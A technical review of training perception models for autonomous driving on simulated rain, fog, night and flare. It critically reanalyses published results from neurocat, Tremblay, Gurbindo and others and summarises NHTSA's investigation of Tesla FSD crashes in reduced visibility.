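$$L = \alpha \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{augmented}} \ell_i \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clear}} \ell_i$$

With 6,000 augmented and 2,000 clear images, α = 0.25 gives both groups equal influence if the individual losses $\ell_i$ are similar. A higher α gives the augmented rain images more influence. Hammam and colleagues found that the results of tuning α varied with the training data, and they do not publish the value they used.

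Showing easy images before hard ones guards against erratic updates early in training, when the model still gets most of the heavy-rain images wrong. A precise schedule comes from a different field, the simulated rocket landings in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026). At each point in training, 15% of the cases have calm weather, and the severity of the rest is random between zero and a cap *c*:

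$$c(n) = \ell_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{n}{0.5\,T}\right)$$

Here *n* is the current training step, *T* the total number of steps and $\ell_{\max}$ the highest severity. For a detector trained for 30 epochs with rain of up to 60 mm per hour, the cap would be 20 mm per hour after 5 epochs and reach 60 mm per hour after 15. The constant share of calm cases helps keep the detector from forgetting clear weather. Hammam and colleagues discuss this kind of ordering but report no experiment with it, so its value for rain augmentation is still unknown.

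Finally, the engineer needs a validation set to choose which epoch or ratio to keep. With only clear images, the engineer may choose a model that has learned little about rain, and with only rainy images, may miss a drop in clear-weather performance. Hammam and colleagues therefore included both in their segmentation experiment. For the detector, they used 1,000 clear images and no rainy ones, so they chose the best epoch by its clear-weather score.

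### What neurocat sold

Hammam and colleagues' report of 30 August 2024 is early work, and they call its results a proof of concept. *Neurocat spotlights high-fidelity data augmentation*, a trade-fair report by Wood (2024), describes neurocat's offer as "Augmentation as a Service". Clients bought tailored augmented images, which neurocat produced with its aidkit software. After retraining, clients reportedly had fewer false positives and better results in bad weather, but Wood gives no figures. According to *neurocat gmbh*, a member profile on the website of the automotive standards association ASAM, users could import aidkit's images directly for retraining. dSPACE, an investor in neurocat, wanted to speed up aidkit's market launch.

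Despite its commercial interest, the company also published a large performance loss in clear weather. The report mentions limits of time and budget. That same month, Assion and colleagues thanked the neurocat team in their acknowledgements for seven years together and wished them well for the next chapters of their lives. This reads like a farewell, so a follow-up by the same team seems unlikely.

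### The detector improved equally in clear weather and rain

Hammam and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 2,000 clear ZOD images for 30 epochs and tested it on 1,000 other clear images and 1,000 images tagged as rain. They compared this baseline with three other versions. The first used random horizontal flips, the second used flips and one copy of each image with simulated rain, and the third processed each image in a batch with three different simulated-rain copies. They do not say whether the third also used flips.

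| Measure | Test images | Baseline | Flips | Flips and one rain copy | Batches with three rain copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | Clear | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| mAP | Rain | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| mAP, clear minus rain | | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| mAP at an overlap of one half | Clear | 0.442 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.466 |
| mAP at an overlap of one half | Rain | 0.414 | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.441 |
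| Fabrication ratio | Clear | 0.359 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.325 |
| Fabrication ratio | Rain | 0.372 | 0.351 | 0.373 | 0.345 |
| Vanishing ratio | Clear | 0.443 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.438 |
| Vanishing ratio | Rain | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.434 | 0.432 |

Batched rain training raised mAP on the rain images by 0.018. Training with flips alone, which add no rain, raised it by 0.012. Batched training also raised mAP on clear images by 0.018, so the gap between clear weather and rain stayed at 0.024. The detector improved slightly in general but, by this measure, did not become more robust to rain.

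Hammam and colleagues report gains of 7.35% in clear weather and 8.14% in rain. The score rose by 0.018 in both conditions, and the percentage is higher in rain only because the baseline score is lower there.

Compared with flips alone, batched training reduced the vanishing ratio, the share of objects missed, by 0.7 percentage points in rain but increased it by 0.5 points in clear weather, which suggests an effect specific to rain. But the fabrication ratio fell more in clear weather (1.8 points) than in rain (0.6 points). Batched training may simply have shifted the detector towards drawing more boxes in rain than in clear weather, which a different confidence threshold could also achieve. The clear-weather figures also contradict the report's claim that batched training was best on every measure, because both of the other augmented versions missed fewer objects.

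Even the small advantage over flips may not be due to rain. Over 30 epochs, the baseline processed 60,000 images and the batched version processed 240,000. Longer training alone may not explain the gain, since the baseline had stopped improving noticeably by then. But the batched version differs from the version with a single rain copy in both the number of copies and their grouping, so the results don't show which change helped. It is also unclear whether the augmented versions started from the COCO model or from the finished baseline. Starting from the baseline would have given them another 30 epochs of training.

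The report gives no repeated runs or error bars, so the spread in mAP between training runs is unknown. Suppose retraining the same detector with different random seeds, which change the order of the images, gave mAP values with a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0042, and a gap of 0.006 or more would arise by chance in about 16% of comparisons.

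The test also left little room for a gain specific to rain, because the baseline lost only about 10% of its mAP on the rain images, some of which show streets after the rain had stopped. Hammam and colleagues chose the best epoch on clear images, so they may have missed a later one that did better in rain.

### Segmentation gained in rain and lost in clear weather

For segmentation, Hammam and colleagues used DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet, a small backbone trained on ImageNet. On 100 ACDC rain images, the mIoU rose 16.1 percentage points, from 0.374 to 0.536. On 100 clear Cityscapes images, it fell 8.0 points, from 0.728 to 0.648. The report gives these as relative changes, a gain of 43% and a loss of 11%.

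The gain is much larger than the detector's, but it may not come from the simulated rain. The training set contained 2,075 clear Cityscapes images and 300 images from ACDC, the dataset also used for the rain test. The text does not say whether the 300 images showed real rain, whether they were augmented or whether the baseline also trained on them. It describes the baseline as trained only on clear weather, which suggests that the baseline's training set had no real rain images.

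The number of ACDC images that Hammam and colleagues used is consistent with all of them showing real rain. They used 500 images, 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) also published labels for 500 images of rain, 400 for training and 100 for validation, and withheld the labels of the test images. This is only circumstantial evidence, since Hammam and colleagues could have taken their training and validation images from other parts of ACDC.

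If the 300 images did show real rain, they could explain the whole gain. The following results, with mIoU in per cent, show how much real and simulated images achieved elsewhere:

| Source and model | Images in question | Test images | mIoU without them | mIoU with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammam and colleagues, DeepLabV3+ | simulated rain and 300 ACDC images | rain | 37.4 | 53.6 |
| Assion and colleagues, DeepLabv3 | 1,820 images with simulated rain streaks | rain | 50.7 | 52.1 |
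| Sakaridis and colleagues, DeepLabv3+ | 400 real ACDC rain images | rain | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| Sakaridis and colleagues, DeepLabv2 | 100 real ACDC images | all four conditions | 38.0 | 47.1 |
| Sakaridis and colleagues, DeepLabv2 | 200 real ACDC images | all four conditions | 38.0 | 49.3 |

Assion and colleagues' best model gained only 1.4 points from augmented images alone, even though they chose it by its score on the test images. The comparison is inexact because their model started from BDD100K and already scored much higher in rain. Still, 400 real rain images raised the score of the same type of model by 23.5 points, and 100 real images of mixed conditions raised it by 9.1. A gain of 16.1 points therefore seems more typical of real images than of simulated ones. Mahin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training only on clear images.

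Training on even clear ACDC images would have helped the model adapt to ACDC's camera and streets. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, while Cityscapes shows mostly German cities. They also placed the camera behind the windscreen in rain and in front of it in clear weather, so a model tested on the rain images has to handle the windscreen as well as the rain.

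The loss of 8 points in clear weather matters because clear weather is much more common than rain in most places. If a vehicle spends a share *q* of its time in rain and the rest in clear weather, the average change in mIoU is 16.1*q* − 8.0(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above about 33%. In a region where it rains 10% of the time, this model would therefore segment the street worse on average than the baseline. This average does not measure safety, since the same loss in mIoU may be more dangerous in rain.

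A mixed validation set does not prevent this loss in clear weather, because a larger gain in rain can outweigh it. The average of the clear and rain scores on the test images rises from 55.1% to 59.2%, so anyone selecting by the average would choose the new model. Hammam and colleagues acknowledge the loss and call for further work on avoiding it. A lower α might reduce it, but they do not show how the two scores change with α.

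Such a loss does not always occur. Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet, a larger segmentation model, on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, compared with 80.4% and 75.0% when trained on each dataset alone. They used 1,600 real images of bad weather, so simulated images might not work as well. A small backbone like MobileNet may also have too little capacity for both conditions. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that its model, trained with generated images of bad weather, scored 2.9 points higher in clear weather than the model it calls ACDC-All.

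Switching between separate models for each kind of weather probably works less well than using one model trained on all of them. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained one HRNet for each of ACDC's four conditions and always used the matching one, the mIoU was 70.9%, while a single HRNet trained on all four reached 75.0%.

Both neurocat experiments cover only rain. The report's abstract lists lens flare at night and objects reflected in a wet street as examples of difficult conditions. The rain images may have included reflections, but neither experiment tested flare or any other effect at night.

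### An experiment that isolates the effect of the rain

Hammam and colleagues' own planning template asks for a defined objective, a list of what varies and what stays fixed, repeated runs and a method of analysis chosen in advance. Their published results include neither repeated runs nor a statistical test. A follow-up with the same detector could compare five training sets:

| Version | Training images | What it helps to show |
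|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,000 clear photographs | the starting point |
| Flips | the same photographs, randomly flipped | the general benefit of more varied images |
| Low contrast | flips, plus copies with reduced contrast | the benefit of a simple corruption |
| Simulated rain | flips, plus copies with physics-based rain | the added benefit of the physics |
| Real rain | flips, plus as many real rain photographs as there are simulated ones | how close the simulation comes to real data |

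All versions should start from the same weights, freeze the same layers and process the same number of images. In the first two, the clear photographs simply appear more often. The gain specific to simulated rain is then

$$G = \left(S^{\text{sim}}_{\text{rain}} - S^{\text{flip}}_{\text{rain}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{sim}}_{\text{clear}} - S^{\text{flip}}_{\text{clear}}\right)$$

where *S* is the mAP on the given test images. For neurocat's batched version, *G* = (0.239 − 0.233) − (0.263 − 0.257) = 0.

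ZOD has enough labelled rain photographs for the version with real rain. These photographs also show new streets, so part of their advantage may come from variety rather than rain. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes a similar experiment, a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues that compared training on real weather, training on simulated weather and cleaning up the images before detection. Cleaning up the images did not necessarily give the best detection results.

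If the real images have no labels, another model can supply them. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) fine-tuned the detector YOLOv8 on boxes from SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model. After fine-tuning, YOLOv8 found more objects in all four example scenes, and its predictions closely resembled SAM3's. It may therefore also learn SAM3's mistakes, so the test images still need labels that people have checked.

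If the simulated version includes some real rain images, as may have happened in neurocat's segmentation experiment, its control must include the same images so that the simulated rain is the only difference between the two.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per version is roughly

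$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the assumed value of 0.003, a difference of 0.006 requires about four runs, or five or six to allow for the uncertainty in σ. A difference of 0.002 would require about 36. For *G*, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a run's rain and clear scores, which may be smaller because a good run tends to raise both.

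The engineer should also set the largest acceptable loss in clear weather before training, for example one percentage point. Among the epochs and settings that stay within this limit on the clear validation images, the engineer keeps the one that scores best on the rain validation images. In the final test, the whole 95% confidence interval for the clear-weather change should lie above −1 point. Neurocat's segmentation model would have failed this test because it lost 8 points in clear weather, regardless of its gain in rain. Pedestrians need their own limit, since a stable mIoU can hide a loss in a single class.

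## Results on real images of rain, fog, night and glare

Training on artificial weather can considerably improve a detector's performance on artificial test images while barely changing it on real ones. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues used a text-prompted image editor to make fog, rain and night scenes. After training on such scenes, the medium-sized YOLOv10 detector reached 49.3% mAP in fog from the driving simulator CARLA, up from 39.5%. When they repeated the experiment with photographs, the same detector reached 25.6% in real fog, compared with 25.5% without the edited images.

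### Fog

In the experiment with photographs, Gurbindo and colleagues trained two versions of each detector. The first was trained on about 5,000 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K. The second was trained on 2,500 such photographs and 2,500 edited ones, so it could not improve merely by seeing more images. The test set had 250 photographs each of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, and 250 clear ones from BDD100K.

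In fog, Faster R-CNN improved from 42.9% to 44.9%, while the smallest YOLOv10 model fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. Either change could be due to chance, because randomly resampling the test images typically shifts each score by 1 to 2 points.

The clear-weather scores cast doubt on the comparison. Faster R-CNN improved from 63.5% to 72.8% on clear photographs, although the second version had trained on half as many of them. In CARLA, the edited images had lowered its clear-weather score from 88.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect. A gain of 9 points suggests that the two training runs on photographs differed in something besides the weather. The gain also widened the gap between clear weather and fog from 20.6 to 27.9 points. The gaps for rain, snow and night widened too, yet Gurbindo and colleagues describe the gap as smaller.

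The group edited 4,247 photographs for each condition, then searched the results by hand for missing objects and implausible images. They discarded 30% of the fog images, 19% of the rain images, 11% of the snow images and 3% of the night images. Physics-based fog doesn't delete objects, so it doesn't need this search.

In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tested physics-based fog on a much larger scale. Their program adds matching fog to camera images and lidar scans, and they applied it to 270,000 training images from the Waymo Open Dataset. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities needed 75% of the images to do about as well as detectors trained on a single density. Because the images saved are simulated, this mainly reduces computing time.

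Mohamed and Huang also compared detectors trained on simulated fog and then real fog with detectors trained only on real fog. They conclude that training on varied simulated fog first is useful. Showing that the fog itself helps also requires a detector trained first on the same Waymo scenes without fog, because a large number of labelled street scenes may help on its own.

A vehicle could instead remove the fog from each image before detection. In experiments with *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated fog at graded densities, training the detector on foggy images worked better than removing the fog first. Standard measures of image quality did not predict which defogged images would help the detector. The images were synthetic, so the ranking could differ in real fog.

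In the older example, Sakaridis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes to adapt segmentation models and detectors to fog, and collected 101 real foggy photographs, called Foggy Driving, for testing. The training fog was simulated and the test fog was real, but the test set is small. If a model's score varies by 15 points from one photograph to the next, its average over 101 photographs is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A gain of one or two points would therefore be hard to establish without comparing the models photograph by photograph.

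### Rain

The edited images did little to improve detection in real rain. Faster R-CNN rose from 34.8% to 37.5% and the smallest YOLOv10 from 14.0% to 14.4%, but the medium YOLOv10 fell from 19.2% to 18.2%. The physics-based rain in A-BDD and neurocat's rain augmentation produced similar gains, 1.4 points for segmentation and 1.8 points for detection.

Halder et al. and Tremblay et al. first measured how much their rendered rain harms existing models, and found average losses of about 15% for detection and 60% for segmentation. Losses varied widely between models. At 200 mm of rain per hour, the detectors lost between 12% and 30% of their clear-weather mAP, while the segmentation model ESPNet lost 85%.

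Real rain harmed the detectors more. Tremblay and colleagues trained YOLOv2 on clear photographs from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and its mAP fell from 32.5% on clear test images to 16.3% on rainy ones. Halder and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's score fell from 19.5% to 10.1%. Both detectors lost about half their score, but part of this loss may come from differences in streets and traffic between the clear and rainy images.

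The rainy images in nuScenes also look different from the simulation. They are dark, with heavy cloud and blurred drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain.

Halder and colleagues then trained Faster R-CNN further on KITTI images with simulated rain. They used 1,000 images at each of four rain rates, increasing from 25 to 100 mm per hour during training. On 1,000 real rainy images from nuScenes, the mAP rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. They report a relative improvement of 15%, but the absolute gain is 1.5 percentage points. The mAP in clear weather also rose, by 0.6 points.

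The segmentation model PSPNet, trained in the same way on Cityscapes, improved from 18.7% to 25.6% in real rain and fell from 40.8% to 39.0% in clear weather. These scores come from 25 rainy and 25 clear nuScenes images, which the group labelled by hand because nuScenes had no pixel labels. With so few images, a few scenes could account for most of the gain in rain.

Tremblay and colleagues compared four approaches with the same detector and the same 609 rainy test images. The first is physics-based rain on 1,000 clear nuScenes photographs. The second is a CycleGAN, a generative network that learns from separate sets of clear and rainy photographs to turn one kind into the other. The third, their hybrid method, adds physics-based rain to the CycleGAN's images. The fourth leaves the detector unchanged and removes the rain from each test image. They also asked 67 people how realistic the artificial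 rain looked:

| Approach | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain | Gap | Realism rating, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 16.2 | – |
| Physics-based rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 0.44 |
| CycleGAN | 32.3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 0.68 |
| Both combined | 30.6 | 19.7 | 10.9 | 0.52 |
| Removing the rain | 32.6 | 18.3 | 14.3 | – |

People rated the CycleGAN's images the most realistic, close to the 0.77 they gave real photographs, but training on them helped less than training on the physics-based rain. The CycleGAN had the advantage of learning from 5,419 real rainy photographs from the same dataset, but its images were small and blurry, which may have made them less useful for training. It is also much older than current image editors, so the result may not apply to them.

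The combined method narrowed the gap with clear weather the most, partly because it lowered the detector's clear-weather score by 1.9 points. Physics-based rain alone gave almost exactly the same score in real rain without this loss.

Whether the physics caused the gain is less clear. The 1,000 photographs showed street scenes that the detector had not seen in its earlier training, and no version of the detector was trained on the same photographs without simulated rain. If the 1.0-point gain in clear weather roughly reflects the contribution of the new scenes, the rain contributed about 2.4 points. Since the test images contain no visible streaks, the detector may have learned to cope with partly hidden and pale objects in general. If so, randomly placed grey streaks might work as well as drops with the correct size and speed.

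The baseline for rain is also uncertain, because one table in the paper gives the untrained detector a score of 11.1%, while the paper's text and the comparison above use 16.3%. With the lower figure, the gain would be 8.6 points instead of 3.4.

Tremblay and colleagues call the gains in real rain "still quite modest". The gains on simulated test images were three to four times as large. At a simulated rain rate of 200 mm per hour, training on physics-based rain raised the detector's mAP from 20.4% to 31.0%. At 100 mm per hour, the combined method raised it from 7.5% to 21.7%.

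The best approach also depends on the task. For Monodepth2, a network that estimates depth, training with physics-based rain left the error in real rain almost unchanged, at 3.54% compared with 3.53%. Removing the rain from the images beforehand reduced the error to 3.09%. The simulated rain probably disturbed training because Monodepth2 learns by matching consecutive video frames, and a streak in one frame does not reappear in the next.

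Training on real rainy photographs may help more than any of these approaches. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv3 on 18,882 nuScenes images, of which 4,449 showed rain. Its mAP was 66.8% by day and 60.2% in rain, a relative loss of only 10%. YOLOv2 lost half its score, but the comparison is rough because the detectors and data splits differ.

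Mirza and colleagues also used the simulator by Halder's group to add rain to KITTI, which lowered YOLOv3's score by 11%. The loss in real rain was similar, at 10%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the detector tested in simulated rain was trained only on clear images, while the training data for the one tested in real rain included thousands of rainy images.

### Night

Among the bad conditions, the largest gain with the edited images came at night. Faster R-CNN's score rose from 34.5% to 41.3%, and its AP for pedestrians rose from 41.5% to 50.0%. The gain in clear weather was larger and is unexplained, so it is doubtful that the night images caused the improvement. The medium YOLOv10's AP for pedestrians at night fell from 22.2% to 17.3%. Both YOLOv10 models also scored poorly in clear weather, and Gurbindo and colleagues suspect a problem with the models' training.

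Physically computed lighting has not shown a clear advantage either. A segmentation model trained on images with Tzevelekakis and colleagues' simulated lamps performed slightly worse than one trained on images that only imitate the general look of night.

Even training on real night photographs may not make a camera-based detector as accurate at night as by day. Mirza and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on the driving dataset A*3D, where night scenes made up 26% of the training images. Its mAP was only 36.5% at night, compared with 68.9% by day, and its AP for pedestrians fell from 55.5% to 19.5%. A detector that uses lidar instead of a camera scored 61.6% at night and 60.4% by day, so the night scenes were probably not inherently harder. A camera may record too little information about pedestrians in the dark, and no training images can restore what is missing.

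### Flare, emergency lights and low sun

No published test seems to isolate how training on simulated lens flare affects a detector in real flare, or how training on simulated reflections affects one on real wet roads. For reflections, the nearest evidence comes from A-BDD. Models trained on its wet-street images did slightly better in real rain than models trained on images with only the overcast effect, while models trained on its puddle images did slightly worse. But the real test photographs showed rain in general and were not selected for strong reflections.

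The nearest evidence on flare concerns flashing emergency lights. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied these lights in *PaniCar* because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They fitted such lights to an ordinary car and filmed it with a Tesla's front camera. The detector SSD's confidence in recognising the car was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with the lights on.

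In a test with a different camera, the detector's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency as the lights. Tracking the car from frame to frame did not compensate for the lost detections. The effect was strongest in the dark. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so their experiments do not show that flashing lights caused the crashes.

To train detectors for this situation, they used two methods to add red or blue lights to 27,500 night photographs from BDD100K. One method placed a random noise pattern somewhere in the picture, and the other used a CycleGAN. Neither computes how light scatters in a lens. They then trained three detectors on BDD100K with these altered photographs and tested them on real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

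For Faster R-CNN, average confidence in the cars rose from 0.63 to 0.80 with the noise pattern and to 0.75 with the CycleGAN. For YOLOv3, it rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with either method. For SSD, it fell from 0.49 to 0.40 with the noise pattern and to 0.31 with the CycleGAN. The crude noise pattern did at least as well as the CycleGAN for all three detectors, so the gain for Faster R-CNN did not require a realistic flare.

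The gain may not have required added lights. The original detectors were trained on COCO's everyday scenes, and the extra training gave them 70,000 driving images. A detector trained on BDD100K without the added lights would have shown how much of the gain came from training on more images of cars and streets.

Higher confidence also does not necessarily mean better detection, because a detector can become more confident about false boxes, which Feldman and colleagues did not count. For YOLOv3, the noise pattern raised the share of detections above a confidence of 0.5 from 51% to 89%, but lowered the share above 0.7 from 33% to 1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the vehicle's confidence threshold.

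Existing flare-removal networks lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 on the unprocessed videos to between 0.44 and 0.59. The network by Wu, He and colleagues lowered it the least. Feldman's group built its own network for removing emergency-light flare. Combined with training on the noise pattern, this network raised YOLOv3's confidence to 0.71, but without that training the confidence fell slightly, to 0.48.

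### Labelling real footage automatically

The largest gain in detection came from real footage without hand-drawn labels. For *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian drove four routes in fog, rain, snow, low sun, weak light and darkness, and kept about 156,000 images after removing near-duplicates. They labelled 750 images by hand for testing and used SAM3, which is too slow to run in a car, to draw boxes in the rest. They then trained YOLOv8, a faster detector, on SAM3's boxes.

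Its average mAP rose from 34.2% to 50.2%, close to SAM3's 56.1%. The largest gain was in low sun on residential streets, from 27.0% to 59.7%. In fog on the highway, mAP rose from 16.8% to 45.5%. No detector trained on simulated weather in the studies above gained as much in real conditions.

However, the comparison is not on equal terms. The test images come from the same drives as the training images. The group kept one image every half second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers only 7 m, so many test images were probably taken shortly before or after a training image. The original YOLOv8 was trained on COCO, not on images from these routes and cameras. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on the same routes and cameras used in the test.

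Gohari and colleagues' scoring method may also increase the gain. They counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a detector that finds the same cars with more confidence gets a higher mAP. The results for single conditions are less certain than the average, because each comes from 30 images with about 127 labelled objects.

SAM3's own mAP was only 26.8% on the unlit highway, so its labels are probably least accurate in the conditions where they would help the detector most. Using its labels also requires a company to have already recorded images of the condition, which simulation does not require.

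The campus route would allow a fairer comparison, because the group also drove it in good light. One copy of YOLOv8 could train on the good-light images with simulated fog, and another on an equal number of real foggy images from the same route. SAM3 would label both sets of images, working on the good-light ones before fog is added. Testing in fog on a different route would keep close neighbours of the training images out of the test set. Gupta and colleagues (2024) also compared training on real and simulated weather.

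### Carrying over to other conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) contains more conditions than anyone can simulate, so training on one condition would be more useful if it also helped in others. The rain experiments on nuScenes offer some evidence that it does. Training with simulated falling streaks improved the detectors by a few points on real images, even though those images showed drops on the lens and a dark sky instead.

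The results of A-BDD and neurocat are less encouraging. Training on A-BDD's simulated fog slightly lowered the average score in real rain, and neurocat's rain training improved its detector as much in clear weather as in rain.

Some effects probably have more in common than others. Fog and the wide glow of a lamp both reduce contrast, so training on one may help with the other. A car's reflection in a wet road adds a shape that looks like a vehicle, and training on fog would not teach a detector to ignore it.

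The detector trained by Gurbindo and colleagues had almost certainly seen edited night images. Their description lists edited training images only for fog, rain and snow, but the stated total of 7,083 images is correct only if the set also contained as many night images as images of each other condition. The detector's gain at night is therefore weak evidence that training on some conditions helps with others. Training it again without the night images, and testing it on the same real night photographs, would show how much the other conditions help.

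### The results side by side

The table gives mAP for detectors, AP for PSPNet and mIoU for the other segmentation models, all in per cent. It gives the average confidence for emergency lights and the error for depth, where lower is better. The last column shows how the score changed in clear weather, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| Real test images | Source and model | Training images or method added | Before | After | Clear weather |
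|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 250 from ACDC | Gurbindo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 2,500 edited images, four conditions | 42.9 | 44.9 | +9.3 |
| | YOLOv10, medium | same | 25.5 | 25.6 | −0.3 |
| | YOLOv10, smallest | same | 20.7 | 18.6 | −1.1 |
| Fog on the highway, 30 | Gohari and colleagues, YOLOv8 | real footage, automatic labels | 16.8 | 45.5 | – |
| Rain, 250 from ACDC | Gurbindo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 2,500 edited images, four conditions | 34.8 | 37.5 | +9.3 |
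| | YOLOv10, medium | same | 19.2 | 18.2 | −0.3 |
| | YOLOv10, smallest | same | 14.0 | 14.4 | −1.1 |
| Rain, 1,000 from ZOD | Hammam and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | three simulated-rain copies of 2,000 images | 22.1 | 23.9 | +1.8 |
| Rain, 100 from ACDC | Hammam and colleagues, DeepLabV3+ | simulated rain and 300 ACDC images, possibly of real rain | 37.4 | 53.6 | −8.0 |
| Rain, from ACDC | Assion and colleagues, DeepLabv3 | 1,820 images with simulated streaks | 50.7 | 52.1 | – |
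| Rain, 609 from nuScenes | Tremblay and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 1,000 images, physics-based rain | 16.3 | 19.7 | +1.0 |
| | YOLOv2 | same images, CycleGAN | 16.3 | 18.1 | −0.3 |
| | YOLOv2 | same images, both combined | 16.3 | 19.7 | −1.9 |
| | YOLOv2 | rain removal, no extra training | 16.3 | 18.3 | +0.1 |
| | Monodepth2 (error) | physics-based rain | 3.53 | 3.54 | +0.19 |
| | Monodepth2 (error) | CycleGAN | 3.53 | 3.40 | −0.07 |
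| | Monodepth2 (error) | both combined | 3.53 | 3.29 | +0.05 |
| | Monodepth2 (error) | rain removal, no extra training | 3.53 | 3.09 | −0.71 |
| Rain, 1,000 from nuScenes | Halder and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 1,000 images at each of four rain rates | 10.1 | 11.6 | +0.6 |
| Rain, 25 from nuScenes | Halder and colleagues, PSPNet | same rain rates | 18.7 | 25.6 | −1.8 |
| Snow, 250 from ACDC | Gurbindo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 2,500 edited images, four conditions | 41.3 | 43.5 | +9.3 |
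| | YOLOv10, medium | same | 22.4 | 21.5 | −0.3 |
| | YOLOv10, smallest | same | 19.7 | 19.1 | −1.1 |
| Night, 250 from ACDC | Gurbindo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 2,500 edited images, four conditions | 34.5 | 41.3 | +9.3 |
| | YOLOv10, medium | same | 18.2 | 16.9 | −0.3 |
| | YOLOv10, smallest | same | 13.6 | 12.6 | −1.1 |
| Emergency lights, YouTube videos | Feldman and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K with noise pattern | 0.63 | 0.80 | – |
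| | Faster R-CNN | BDD100K with CycleGAN lights | 0.63 | 0.75 | – |
| | YOLOv3 | either method | 0.50 | 0.54 | – |
| | SSD | BDD100K with noise pattern | 0.49 | 0.40 | – |
| | SSD | BDD100K with CycleGAN lights | 0.49 | 0.31 | – |
| Low sun on residential streets, 30 | Gohari and colleagues, YOLOv8 | real footage, automatic labels | 27.0 | 59.7 | – |
| All 24 combinations of route and bad condition, 720 | Gohari and colleagues, YOLOv8 | same | 34.2 | 50.2 | – |

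## From test scores to rare events on the road

A gain of two points of mAP in real rain does not necessarily prevent crashes, because a missed object leads to a crash only if it is in the vehicle's path, the detector keeps missing it, and neither the driver nor another sensor compensates. A US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns the whole sequence from missed object to crash.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

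The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. It initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which Teslas had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) engaged. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, but a driver has to supervise it.

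On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had by then counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that glare or dust had impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

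The suspected defect has also changed, from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect the impairment and warn the driver now. Tesla introduced its impairment detection when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

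A second document of the same date and title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), mentions another remedy, "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Working with the sensor's raw counts could preserve faint differences that normal image processing discards. But it cannot recover detail in saturated pixels, and light that the lens scatters onto the image of a dark pedestrian still adds noise.

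In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that resemble the results of a severity sweep (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It requested the greatest distances at which Tesla's sensors detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility where known. For two versions of Tesla's impairment detection, it also requested the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data, and the number of true and false alarms. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain that wipers can remove. But much of the research on augmentation concerns rain, and A-BDD, for example, has no method for simulating dust.

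NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers from 12 August to 23 September. The answers about training data and sensor range were still due on 12 August. The public may see little of the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the case page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

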